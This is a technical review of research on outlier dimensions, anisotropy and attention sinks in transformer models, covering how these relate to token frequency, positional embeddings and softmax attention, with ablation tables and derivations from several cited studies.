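In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) proposed that the size and diversity of the training data cause outliers. They examined 39 image models, including 16 CLIP encoders that stay fairly accurate on altered versions of ImageNet, such as sketches. For each model, they averaged the kurtosis of the final output vector over ImageNet's test images.

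Many of the CLIP encoders had a kurtosis far above 3, the value for normally distributed coordinates. Models with the same architectures trained only on ImageNet had values near 3. CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions, a smaller dataset that pairs ImageNet images with their original text, also had values near 3. Fine-tuning the robust encoders on ImageNet lowered both their kurtosis and their robustness.

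CLIP learns from captions, so skewed word frequency could affect the image encoder through the text. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the ImageNet-Captions models also learned from natural text and had no outliers. Crabbé and colleagues instead suggest that large, diverse data produce both the outliers and the robustness. However, they did not vary size and diversity separately, and the larger datasets differ in many other ways.

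Crabbé and colleagues' explanation does not fit the small vision transformer that Bondarenko and colleagues trained on ImageNet alone, which had extreme outliers. The two results are compatible if the outliers exist only inside the network. Bondarenko and colleagues averaged over the outputs of attention layers, while Crabbé and colleagues looked at the final vector. A model can lose its outliers before that point, so a kurtosis near 3 at the output is weak evidence that it has none elsewhere.

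Some of the CLIP encoders with outliers were ResNets, which rely on convolution, an operation that combines neighbouring pixels. Crabbé and colleagues describe these as the first outliers observed outside transformers. But CLIP's ResNets use an attention layer to combine image features into one final vector, and the measurements come from that vector. The results therefore show that a model can have outliers without a full stack of attention layers, but they don't establish whether it can have them without any attention.

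### Protein and speech models

Puccetti and colleagues also looked for outliers in ESM, which learns from protein sequences, and Wav2Vec, which learns from recorded speech, and found none in either. They attribute this to the models' small vocabularies of 30 to 40 "tokens", compared with tens of thousands in language models. They take this as a hint that the distribution of the training data is central to the emergence of outliers.

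The explanation is reasonable for proteins. Their sequences consist mostly of 20 amino acids, and the most common is only about nine times as frequent as the rarest. There are almost no extremely rare tokens, so the frequency account would predict weak outlier dimensions or none.

Speech models fit the vocabulary-size explanation less well. Wav2Vec takes in a continuous sound wave, so it has no input vocabulary. Its small set of tokens consists of the letters that a fine-tuned version outputs, whereas pretraining uses a much larger inventory of learned sound units. ViT is a bigger problem for the explanation because it has no vocabulary either, yet Puccetti and colleagues found outliers in it. A large vocabulary therefore cannot be a general requirement for outliers.

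They give no numbers for the negative results on ESM and Wav2Vec, and their search may have missed outliers because of its criteria. The rule they used was designed for BERT's LayerNorm parameters, but language models without LayerNorm parameters still develop outliers. Measuring the activations of ESM and Wav2Vec directly would give a clearer answer. Even if those measurements confirmed that neither model has outliers, token frequency might not be the reason, because the models also differ from BERT in architecture, training objective and the kind of structure in their data.

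### Whether self-attention makes hidden states anisotropic

If anisotropy comes from rare tokens, models without a long tail of rare tokens should have much less of it. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, measured the average cosine similarity in five language models that read characters or bytes. All five were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer. The three that also predict characters or bytes (ByT5, CANINE-c and MANTa-LM) tended to be more anisotropic than the two that predict words or pieces of words.

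This is good evidence against a long tail of rare subwords as the only cause, but it doesn't rule out every kind of frequency skew. Character frequencies are skewed too. In English text, spaces are hundreds of times more common than the letter z. A byte vocabulary also contains a few values that never occur in valid text, so ByT5 has some outputs that are always wrong.

Anisotropy also appears in some speech and image transformers. Every layer of the speech models Wav2Vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper had an average cosine of at least 0.2, whereas random directions in a space of 768 coordinates rarely give a cosine above 0.1. Among image transformers, BEiT and DeiT were anisotropic in some layers, but MiT was close to isotropic throughout and ViT's averages were low in every layer. Most convolutional networks were also isotropic. Anisotropy can therefore arise in models that process images rather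 than words, but the results for MiT and ViT are hard to reconcile with the claim that self-attention makes it inevitable.

Comparing these results with those of Puccetti and colleagues suggests that outliers and anisotropy can occur separately. Puccetti and colleagues found outliers in ViT, where Godey and colleagues measured little anisotropy, and none in Wav2Vec, where every layer is anisotropic. The two groups may have used different versions of these models, and a coordinate with a mean near zero can vary greatly without raising the average cosine. Still, an explanation of anisotropy in speech models would not necessarily explain outlier dimensions.

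Godey and colleagues also checked whether anisotropy correlates with the norm of the mean hidden state across layers. It did in most subword models, but not in HuBERT, one version of Whisper or CANINE-c. They take this to mean that anisotropy does not always come from a shared drift. But average cosine depends on the norm of the mean relative to the typical norm of a hidden state. If hidden states have larger norms in some layers, the correlation can disappear even when a shared drift causes all the anisotropy.

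### How attention could produce a shared drift

The proposed mechanism involves the query and key vectors that attention compares. A token's query represents the information relevant to it, and its key is what other tokens' queries are matched against. The score for token $i$ attending to token $j$ is proportional to the dot product $q_i\cdot k_j$, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The weights are sharp when most of the attention goes to a few tokens.

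Godey and colleagues first added the same vector to all the inputs of a single untrained transformer block. The outputs were slightly more similar to one another than the inputs, whatever the length of the added vector. Attention became sharper as the vector grew longer. They then followed one of the MultiBERTs models through training. In most attention heads, the average query and the average key came to point in similar or opposite directions, while attention became sharper overall. They conclude that training favours sharp attention, which pulls the vectors away from the origin.

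Alignment between the average query and the average key is not enough to sharpen attention, however. If $\bar k$ is the average key, the score splits into two parts:

$$q_i\cdot k_j = q_i\cdot\bar k + q_i\cdot(k_j-\bar k)$$

The first part is the same for every token $j$, so it cancels in the softmax, and a large average key has no effect by itself. A large average query $\bar q$ adds $\bar q\cdot(k_j-\bar k)$ to the score of token $j$ whichever token is attending, so all tokens attend more to the same few keys. This would explain why sharper attention and a shared component in the queries occur together, but not why the keys would drift.

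The experiments do not show whether drift or sharp attention comes first. In the untrained block, Godey and colleagues added the drift themselves and observed its effect on attention. In the trained model, drift and sharper attention developed during the same period. They say that they correlate factors without identifying causes, and that they have not shown sharp attention to be impossible without anisotropy. MultiBERTs models learn from ordinary text, so token frequency could have contributed to their drift. It could not have done so in speech or image models, but no saved training checkpoints were available for those.

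Frequency still has a part in the theory of Bernas and colleagues, which treats embeddings as points scattered around ideal positions on a curved surface, with common tokens staying closest to theirs. A small enough piece of a curved surface is nearly flat, so the model's vectors reflect little of the curvature and vary along fewer directions than the surface would allow. Syntax may also favour a few directions. The argument assumes the effect of frequency, so it shows how frequency could contribute to anisotropy but not whether anisotropy would occur without it.

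### The Pythia counterexample

*Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) reports that the larger Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces and adjust their final LayerNorm in a way that favours isotropy. These models are ordinary transformers with self-attention, so attention alone cannot guarantee anisotropy at the output.

The same result suggests that skewed token frequency is not enough to cause anisotropy. All the standard Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order, so their token frequencies were equally skewed, and all have separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Differences in data or weight tying therefore can't explain why the larger models in particular are isotropic.

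Part of the disagreement may be about where in the network to measure anisotropy. Godey and colleagues look for high similarity in any layer, but a model can have it in the middle layers and lose it at the final normalization. Delisle and Tan's results suggest that this happens in Pythia, where a single direction dominates the middle layers' hidden states. Self-attention could then promote anisotropy inside the network without determining what reaches the unembedding matrix.

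Isotropic output would not rule out outlier dimensions either, since Macocco and colleagues found them in the last layer of Pythia-12B.

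## Final-layer outlier dimensions and the prediction of frequent tokens

Macocco and colleagues studied eight recent language models. In five of them, between 12 and 38 very large coordinates in the last layer raise the scores of common tokens in almost every context. This is the clearest known link between outlier dimensions and token frequency, although it concerns the tokens a model predicts rather than those it reads. BERT, however, predicts common tokens more often when its outliers are removed. The two results are probably compatible, despite seeming to conflict, because the experiments removed different parts of the computation.

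Favouring common tokens is a sensible default for a language model. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the ten most frequent tokens make up about 23 to 25% of a corpus. If 30,000 tokens follow Zipf's law exactly, a model that ignores context has a loss of 7.3 when it assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency, and 10.3 when it assigns every token the same probability.

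### Predictions without the outliers

Macocco and colleagues gave each model 50,000 passages of 100 words from WikiText-103 and recorded its most probable next token for each. They then set the last layer's outlier dimensions to zero and repeated the test. They calculated the slope in the table by fitting a line to the logarithm of how often a model predicts a token against the logarithm of the token's frequency in the corpus. A slope of 1 means that predictions are proportional to frequency.

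| Model | Outliers | Accuracy, full | Accuracy, ablated | Distinct tokens, full | Distinct tokens, ablated | Slope, full | Slope, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 | 1.35 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 | 1.23 | 1.06 |
| Llama-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 | 1.24 | 0.64 |
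| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 | 1.22 | 0.95 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 | 1.34 | 1.25 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 | 1.27 | 1.72 |

After ablation, the first five models were less accurate but predicted a wider variety of tokens. When one token is ten times as common as another, the full Pythia-12B model predicts it about 22 times as often, and the ablated model predicts it 5.5 times as often. The rank correlation between corpus frequency and prediction frequency fell from 0.70 to 0.53. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed any model's accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

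Because the test counts only the top prediction, the full models can have a slope above 1 without overrating common tokens. If "the" has a probability of 30% in each of a hundred contexts and every alternative has less, a model with accurate probabilities predicts "the" a hundred times and is right about thirty times. The change in slope after ablation is therefore more informative than the slope before it.

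Macocco and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping the outlier dimensions in the last layer and zeroing all the others. Pythia-12B then predicted only 195 different tokens, with "the" and "a" making up 41% of its predictions. When they kept 36 random dimensions instead, it predicted about 7,250 different tokens and was almost never right. With only its outliers kept, Llama-8B predicted "in", "and", a comma or an opening bracket about 80% of the time. Mistral-7B fits the pattern of predicting frequent tokens less well, since its most common predictions included "two" and "large" as well as "the" and "a".

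Pythia-12B was still right 4.7% of the time in the reverse test. Based on the counts, its accuracy would have been at most about 4%, and probably less than 3%, if its choices had been unrelated to the context. The outliers therefore seem to carry a little information about the context, as well as favoring common tokens in general.

### How 36 coordinates raise the score of "the"

A logit is a sum over coordinates, so Macocco and colleagues could split it into a contribution from the set $O$ of outlier dimensions and a contribution from all the others:

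$$z_v = \sum_{j\in O} W_{vj}h_j \;+\; \sum_{j\notin O} W_{vj}h_j$$

When Pythia-12B predicts "States", its 36 outliers still add about 5 to the logit of "the", roughly as much as when it predicts "the". Adding 5 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by $e^5$, or about 148. The outliers add only a modest amount to the logit of "States", but the model still predicts it because the other 5,084 coordinates put it ahead of "the" by a larger margin. For example, if the outliers add 5 to "the" and 1 to "States", the other coordinates must put "States" ahead by more than 4.

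Macocco and colleagues had considered another possibility, that the outliers lower the scores of common tokens in contexts where those tokens would be wrong. To check, they looked at tokens that a model predicts equally often with and without its outliers, such as "times" and "command" in Pythia-12B. In all five models, the outliers kept favouring common tokens in these contexts and the remaining coordinates outweighed them. (In OLMo2-13B, the outliers' contributions are negative, but less so for common tokens, which has the same effect.)

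The choice of tokens may favour this result. If the outliers had been suppressing "the" in some contexts, removing them would have changed the predictions there, and the tokens involved would probably not have qualified for the test.

Macocco and colleagues conclude that the outliers act like a constant term. Zeroing the outliers removes both their average value and any information their variation carries, so the loss of 8.7 points in Pythia-12B could come from either. Replacing each outlier with its average would test the conclusion directly. If the outliers do act like a constant, the predictions should hardly change.

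The outliers' activations and unembedding entries also tend to correlate more strongly with token frequency than those of other coordinates. Some of these correlations are negative, but a negative activation multiplied by a negative entry still raises a logit. Many ordinary coordinates also have strong correlations, however, and Macocco and colleagues did not test the effect of removing them.

Context still affects how strongly a model favors common tokens. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* reports that the tokens that appear among the likely candidates in a great many contexts are frequent ones, and that their scores depend on the context.

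### Where the large values come from

Because these activations are large for most inputs, Macocco and colleagues looked for fixed parameters that could produce them. They decomposed the output matrix of the last feed-forward network into directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix writes along them. In each direction, they marked the coordinates more than three standard deviations from the mean. In Pythia-12B, 4 of the 7 marked coordinates in the strongest direction were outlier dimensions, as were 25 of the 43 in the next, where about 0.3 coordinates would be expected to overlap by chance.

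The final LayerNorm showed a similar overlap. Outlier dimensions had 20 of its 39 extreme biases and 16 of its 52 extreme scaling factors. In Llama-8B and OPT-13B, only the feed-forward matrix seemed to contribute, while in StableLM-12B the scaling factors were the clearest source. Macocco and colleagues did not change any of these parameters to see whether the outliers shrank, so how much each one contributes is unknown.

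The final LayerNorm may also explain why most of these coordinates are not outliers in earlier layers. The model computes logits from the output of this LayerNorm, and a large scaling factor or bias there could turn an ordinary coordinate into an outlier.

Pythia's developers published copies of the model saved during training, which show when the outliers appear.

| Training step | Outliers | Also outliers at the end | Accuracy, full | Accuracy, ablated |
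|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 2,000 | 7 | 3 | 26.4% | 26.5% |
| 3,000 | 22 | 7 | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| 4,000 | 38 | 11 | 31.1% | 30.7% |
| 5,000 | 42 | 12 | 32.4% | 30.7% |
| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 37.6% | 34.3% |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 41.1% | 35.7% |
| 143,000 | 36 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |

Most of the early growth happens around steps 3,000 to 4,000, but the set of outlier dimensions keeps changing. Only 11 of the 38 outliers at step 4,000 are outliers at the end of training, and half of the final 36 were not outliers at step 64,000. The model's dependence on its outliers grows throughout, from 0.2 points of accuracy at step 3,000 to 8.7 at the end.

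At step 500, the model already predicted "the", "and" and "of" more often than they occur, although it had only one outlier dimension and removing it did not worsen its predictions. The model had therefore learned to favour common tokens by some other mechanism. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the outlier dimensions later replace this mechanism and leave the other dimensions free for predictions that depend on context. The timing is consistent with this, but they did not trace the earlier mechanism or show that it weakens.

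### The three models that differ

OPT-13B and Gemma-9B have only four and six outliers, respectively, and zeroing them lowers accuracy by less than half a point. OPT-13B's outliers are the most extreme in the study, on average 29 standard deviations above the mean, yet their contributions to the logits add up to almost nothing. With only its outliers left, OPT-13B predicts "I" for 92% of passages and is almost never right. "I" may simply be the token with the highest logit when nearly all the logits are close together.

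These are the only two of the eight models with tied weights. Using the outliers to favour common tokens would require a strong frequency pattern in those columns of the shared matrix, which a tied model would also feed into its first layer. But tying does not rule out such a pattern, because GPT-2 ties its weights and still encodes frequency in its embedding matrix. Gemma-9B is also the only one of the eight trained to imitate a larger model, so two models are too few to isolate the reason.

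The outliers in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B could have a different function. Macocco and colleagues suggest a function similar to that of massive activations, which affect attention. In *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, Qiu proposes that fixed dimensions with persistently large values rescale the rest of the hidden state. A coordinate that grows before the normalization makes all the others smaller after it. Zeroing a coordinate after the final normalization could not reveal this function, because the rescaling would already have happened.

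StableLM-12B is a stronger exception, because it depends on its outliers more than any other model in the study. Removing them lowers its accuracy by 19.2 points and makes it predict fewer distinct tokens and favour common ones more. With only the outliers, its median loss is 27.8, which is worse than the 11.5 it would get by guessing uniformly among its roughly 100,000 tokens. The outliers therefore probably work only in combination with other coordinates.

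Whether a model uses its outlier dimensions to favour common tokens may depend on whether its final normalization has a bias. Four of the five models without a bias use them this way (Gemma-9B is the exception), compared with only one of the three models with a bias, Pythia-12B. A large, nearly constant activation can act as a bias, so models without the bias parameter may benefit more from such an activation. This evidence is only suggestive, because the eight models differ in many other ways.

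### Frequency in biases, embeddings and neurons

A model can also store the same preference for frequent tokens in its parameters. In GPT-2, the bias vector $b$ of the final LayerNorm adds $w_v\cdot b$ to the logit of token $v$ in every context, where $w_v$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found that this product rises with token frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.78 in the smallest GPT-2. BERT has a similar bias in its prediction head, the dense layer and LayerNorm between its last layer and the logits, and the correlation in BERT-base is 0.84.

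They then removed the bias and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare each model's average prediction with the token frequencies in its training data. A higher divergence means a worse match.

| Model | Divergence with bias | Divergence without bias |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| BERT-large | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
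| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Without the bias, the smallest GPT-2 gives rare words far too much probability, and its perplexity rises from 19.4 to 65.9. The perplexity of GPT-2 XL rises only from 11.4 to 12.1. The larger models match the token frequencies almost as well without the bias, so they must store most of the frequency information elsewhere, perhaps in activations that hardly change between contexts.

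Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, explain why the information might collect in a few coordinates. If $\bar p_v$ is the average probability a model gives token $v$, and $\bar h$ is its average final hidden state, then

$$\log \bar p_v \approx w_v\cdot\bar h - B$$

where $B$ is the same for all tokens. The formula replaces the logarithm of an average with an average of logarithms, which is accurate only if a token's logit doesn't vary much between contexts. A linear fit of this form nevertheless explained 86 to 89% of the variance in log probability in four decoder models, and only a few coordinates had a strong relation to it.

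In this formula, the weight on coordinate $j$ is its average activation $\bar h_j$. A coordinate with a very large average therefore has the most influence on the average probability the model assigns to a token, and many final-layer outlier dimensions should have such averages. Cho and colleagues did not check whether their few coordinates were outliers in this sense. They did show that the encoding affects predictions, because editing a few entries in one token's row could raise or lower its average probability by a chosen factor of up to 20. In the smallest GPT-2, the result typically missed the target by a factor of about 1.2.

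Individual neurons in the feed-forward network can also adjust for frequency. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) defined a frequency direction for Pythia-410M by taking the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracting the average. They fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured how much the loss changed, then repeated this while holding the logits constant along the frequency direction. If a neuron's effect shrank substantially, the neuron must have acted mostly through that direction. They found such neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, and in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1B.

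One of these neurons, number 417 in the last layer, lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. Its activity nevertheless brings the model's output closer to the overall token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model would otherwise predict common tokens more often than they occur.

This neuron could partly correct a constant preference for common tokens like the one in Pythia-12B. The two mechanisms may overlap, because a neuron writes to the whole hidden state, including any outlier dimensions. Macocco and colleagues leave this question to future work, and the two studies examined models of very different sizes.

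### Why BERT gives the opposite result

Puccetti and colleagues masked 15% of the tokens in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences and compared BERT's predictions with and without outlier dimensions 308 and 381. Without them, BERT predicted common tokens more often and rare ones less often. RoBERTa without its outliers predicted its end-of-text marker especially often. They show these results in two scatter plots per model and report no slope or correlation to compare with the decoder results.

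The predictions also became less grammatical. After the ablation, BERT filled only 35% of masked adjective positions with adjectives. It filled 16% with nouns and 10% with punctuation. Punctuation tokens are common, but most individual nouns are not especially common, so part of the change is more likely a general loss of accuracy than a shift towards common tokens.

The results probably contradict each other because the ablations were in different places. Puccetti and colleagues zeroed the LayerNorm parameters for these coordinates in all twelve layers but left intact the prediction head, which contains the bias that favours common tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT-base's vectors in the head are nearly perpendicular to this bias before the model adds it, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08 (random directions would give about 0.03). The ablation by Puccetti and colleagues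 therefore damaged BERT's use of context but left most of its preference for common tokens in place, while the ablation by Macocco and colleagues had roughly the opposite effect.

In the invented example below, each logit is the sum of a score from context and a fixed score for the token's frequency. The candidate tokens are "States" and "the" in one sentence, and "the" and "his" in another.

| Sentence and token | Context score | Frequency score | Full logit | Context score halved | Frequency score removed |
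|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "States" | 9 | 1 | **10** | 5.5 | **9** |
| A: "the" | 2 | 5 | 7 | **6** | 2 |
| B: "the" | 6 | 5 | **11** | **8** | 6 |
| B: "his" | 7 | 3 | 10 | 6.5 | **7** |

Damage to the same kind of model can make it predict "the" more often or less often. The full model predicts "the" in one of the two sentences. If damage halves the context scores, it predicts "the" in both, as in BERT. If the frequency scores disappear instead, it predicts "the" in neither, as in Pythia-12B.

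If this explanation is right, BERT's shift towards common tokens may have little to do with outliers. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia-410M's output moves closer to the overall token frequencies when the model is less certain. Almost any damage that makes BERT less certain could have a similar effect. Researchers could test this by damaging random parameters until the loss rises as much as it does when the outliers are removed. They could also remove the head's bias together with the outliers, which should reduce the preference for common tokens if the bias is its source.

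General damage cannot explain why the five decoders predicted common tokens less often even as they became less accurate, so their outliers must have a more specific connection to frequency.

Macocco and colleagues suggest that the difference could also arise because BERT is an encoder and their models are all decoders. But architecture alone evidently does not determine the direction of the effect, since StableLM-12B is also a decoder and its predictions changed in the same direction as BERT's, even though the ablation covered only the last layer. Perhaps its outliers carry information about context, or lower the probability of common tokens that other coordinates make more likely.

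The two studies also define outliers differently. Puccetti and colleagues require that removing them damages the model, and OPT-13B's outliers would probably fail that test. Applying both definitions and both ablations to one encoder and one decoder would show how much of the studies' disagreement comes from their methods.

### The token read and the token predicted

BERT's outliers correlate with the frequency of the input token, whereas the decoder results concern the frequency of the predicted token. The two frequencies are hard to separate in ordinary text because common tokens often follow one another, as in "of the". Neither group held one frequency fixed while varying the other. A suitable test would compare common and rare input tokens that lead to the same prediction, then compare contexts in which the same input token leads to common and rare predictions.

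Masked prediction partly separates the frequency of the input token from that of the predicted token. At most masked positions, BERT receives the same mask token whatever the missing word is, so the input token's frequency is constant. The outliers could still affect the prediction through the vectors of the surrounding words, which BERT uses as context. A correlation between the outliers and input frequency is therefore no reason to expect ablation to make BERT predict common tokens more or less often.

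### From function to cause

For the five models, the evidence supports the title of Macocco and colleagues' study, *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*. But a coordinate may be useful for predicting common tokens without having grown large for that reason, just as the outliers in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* existed before the fine-tuned models used them for classification.

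The gradient does suggest how skewed frequencies could produce a large constant component in the last layer. If $t$ is the correct token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the final hidden state is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_v p_v w_v - w_t$$

At the start of training, when all $V$ probabilities are about $1/V$, the average gradient over a text with token frequencies $f_v$ is

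$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_v w_v - \sum_v f_v w_v$$

Gradient descent moves the hidden state away from the plain average of the embeddings and towards their frequency-weighted average. This shift is the same in every context, so a bias or a nearly constant activation is a simple way to produce it. If all tokens were equally frequent, the two averages would be equal and the shift would be zero.

The push also vanishes once the model's average predictions match the token frequencies. Pythia-12B had learned to favour common tokens by step 500, before most of its outliers appeared, so the push probably cannot explain their later growth by itself. It is not specific to one coordinate either, since the two averages can differ in any direction.

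The need to predict common tokens is not enough to produce outliers. The small model that Caples and Neuhaus trained with gradient descent had no outliers but reached the same loss as the version trained with Adam, so it must have learned which tokens are common and stored this in some other form. To test whether the need to predict common tokens contributes to outliers, one could count the final-layer outliers in decoders trained on text with flattened output frequencies.

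## Position, delimiters and attention sinks as competing causes

The tokens with the largest outlier values, such as CLS, SEP and full stops, are very common, but they also have special places in the text and carry little meaning. Two rival accounts of the outliers are based on these other properties. One attributes the outliers in BERT and RoBERTa to position embeddings. According to the other, an attention head must attend to something even when it has nothing useful to add, and large activations mark a suitable token. The attention account has good experimental support for the massive activations of recent decoders. It explains BERT's outliers less completely, and it barely explains those in the last layer.

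### Outliers in the positional embeddings

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2021), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, looked for coordinates that regularly hold the largest or smallest value in a hidden state. They ran film reviews and Quora questions through BERT-base and RoBERTa-base and collected about 3.6 million hidden states from each model. In BERT, coordinate 557 held the smallest value in 96.6% of them. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 held the largest value in all of them, and coordinate 77 held the smallest in 88%.

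Coordinates 77 and 588 are the same two RoBERTa outliers that Puccetti and colleagues link to token frequency, so the two explanations compete directly. The BERT coordinate differs from the familiar 308 and 381, perhaps because Luo and colleagues used a different release of the model.

In BERT, the learned vector for the first position has an extreme value at dimension 557, but the vectors for other positions do not, and neither do the token or segment embeddings. In RoBERTa, dimension 588 has the largest entry in 99.8% of the positional vectors from the fourth onwards. Some LayerNorm parameters at these dimensions are also unusually large. For example, in each of BERT's first ten layers, the scaling factor at dimension 557 is among the six largest in the LayerNorm after attention.

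Luo and colleagues conclude that the outliers begin in the positional embeddings. LayerNorm's parameters then restore the large values after each normalization, and the residual connections carry them to higher layers.

The idea that outliers are carried up from the input fits RoBERTa better than BERT. Nearly every position in RoBERTa starts with a large value at coordinate 588, while in BERT only the first position starts with a large value. A large scaling factor can only enlarge an existing value, so the values at BERT's other tokens must come from something else, such as a bias or attention to the first token. BERT-large is harder to explain because its most extreme coordinate changes from 896 in the first ten layers to 678, then 122 and finally 928, whereas a value carried up from the input would keep its index.

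Luo and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on each layer to predict a token's position from its hidden state. They measured the contribution of coordinate $i$ as

$$c_i = |w_i v_i|$$

where $v_i$ is the coordinate's value and $w_i$ the classifier's weight on it. The outliers had the highest contributions of any coordinates. But the classifier had no bias term, and a large, nearly constant coordinate can serve as one. It would be useful here because early positions are more common than late ones in a set of short sentences. A coordinate could therefore contribute a great deal without containing any information about position.

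### Training without positional embeddings

A stronger test came from pretraining RoBERTa-base twice on the same Wikipedia text, once with positional embeddings and once without. The model with positional embeddings developed an outlier at coordinate 81, which held the largest value in 82.6% of hidden states. The model without them had no such outlier, so skewed token frequencies alone were not enough to produce one.

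However, the model without positional embeddings was much worse. Its perplexity was 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the model with them, because a transformer encoder that receives no positions treats its input as an unordered bag of words. As with the replacement model of Puccetti and colleagues, the outliers may be missing because the model learned so much less. It had still learned something about frequency, since its perplexity was well below the roughly 1,500 of the model in the Zipf example, which knows only how common each token is. A model can apparently learn that much about frequency without these outliers.

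Puccetti and colleagues reply that both mechanisms may operate. They would expect positional embeddings to matter most in early layers, and they note that in each model, the depth at which removal does the most damage differs between the two outliers. This is weak evidence for two separate origins, because Luo and colleagues found both RoBERTa outliers in the positional embeddings, and one cannot tell where a value came from by finding the layer where removing it does the most damage.

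Extreme values do not always require positional embeddings. Llama models develop massive activations even though they have no positional vectors in their input and encode position by rotating the queries and keys inside attention. A decoder can also distinguish the first token without any positional encoding, because that token has no earlier tokens to attend to.

### The first token and the full stop

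Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the values of the highest-variance coordinate in layer 11 of each of their four models. Rogue dimensions often had distinct values at position 0 (the first token), full stops, or both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, tokens at position 0 of different inputs had an average cosine similarity above 0.99. For tokens at other positions, the average was 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa.

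The GPT-2 result is more informative than the RoBERTa one. RoBERTa normally receives the same start marker at position 0, so we would expect its vectors there to be alike. GPT-2 usually runs without a start marker, so its first token is whatever word begins the passage. If it was run that way here, common and rare words end up with almost the same hidden state because they come first.

Position 0 still accounts for little of the overall anisotropy. In sequences of 128 tokens, fewer than 2% of random token pairs include a first token, and the other pairs have an average cosine similarity of about 0.6.

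### Why an attention head needs a sink

The attention account starts with the softmax. When a head updates token $i$, it gives each available token $j$ a weight $a_{ij}$ based on a score $s_{ij}$, then adds up the tokens' value vectors $v_j$, which hold the information the head can pass on:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}v_j$$

Attention weights are always positive and sum to 1. A head that attends from verbs to their subjects, for example, must still distribute its full attention when the current token is a comma. If it spreads that attention evenly, it adds an average of irrelevant information to the hidden state.

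It can avoid this by attending to a token with a very small value vector. Suppose one such token, the attention sink, receives weight $a$ and has value vector $v_s$. If $\hat o$ is the output the head would have produced from the other tokens alone, the actual output is

$$o = (1-a)\,\hat o + a\,v_s$$

When $v_s$ is close to zero, the sink scales the head's output by a factor of $1-a$. With 99% of the attention on the sink, the head adds about 1% of what it otherwise would.

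For an attention sink to receive nearly all the attention, its score must be much higher than the other tokens' scores. In a sequence of 512 tokens where the other 511 have equal scores, the sink's score must be about 10.8 higher to receive 99% of the attention and about 13.1 higher to receive 99.9%. No finite difference makes the remaining weights exactly zero, so training can keep pushing the scores apart. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko and colleagues argue that this pressure causes outliers elsewhere in the network. The sink token needs a distinctive feature that gives it a high score for many queries, and a few very large coordinates provide one.

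If outliers arise because attention heads need extreme scores to do nothing, then making it easier for heads to do nothing should shrink the outliers. Bondarenko et al. (2023) tested this with two methods. Clipped softmax stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts them off at zero, so a moderate difference in scores can produce an exact zero. Gated attention adds a gate that can turn down a head's output. Both methods led to significantly smaller outliers in BERT, OPT and vision transformers, with similar or better performance. The BERT result is especially relevant because the frequency account was developed for that model.

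*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) tried to isolate what the sink provides. The experiment compared five GPT-2 models with different forms of attention. Outliers still formed in models whose attention had only an added bias, whether the bias was fixed or depended on the context. They did not form when the model could scale its attention output according to the context:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(Q,K,V) = S_c(x)\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

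Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values, and the learned scale $S_c(x)$ serves the same purpose as the factor $1-a$ above. A fifth design, which gave attention an extra learned key and value, also prevented the outliers. The extra key can take attention away from the real tokens, which also lets a head reduce its output. Sun, Chen and colleagues had earlier removed massive activations from small GPT-2 models in a similar way.

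### How the first token acquires its spike

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, half attention and half feed-forward. The massive activations appear in block 4, a feed-forward block, and persist until block 62 adds values of nearly the same size and opposite sign.

In block 4, the output at a spike coordinate $k$ is approximately

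$$F_k(\tilde h) \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta$$

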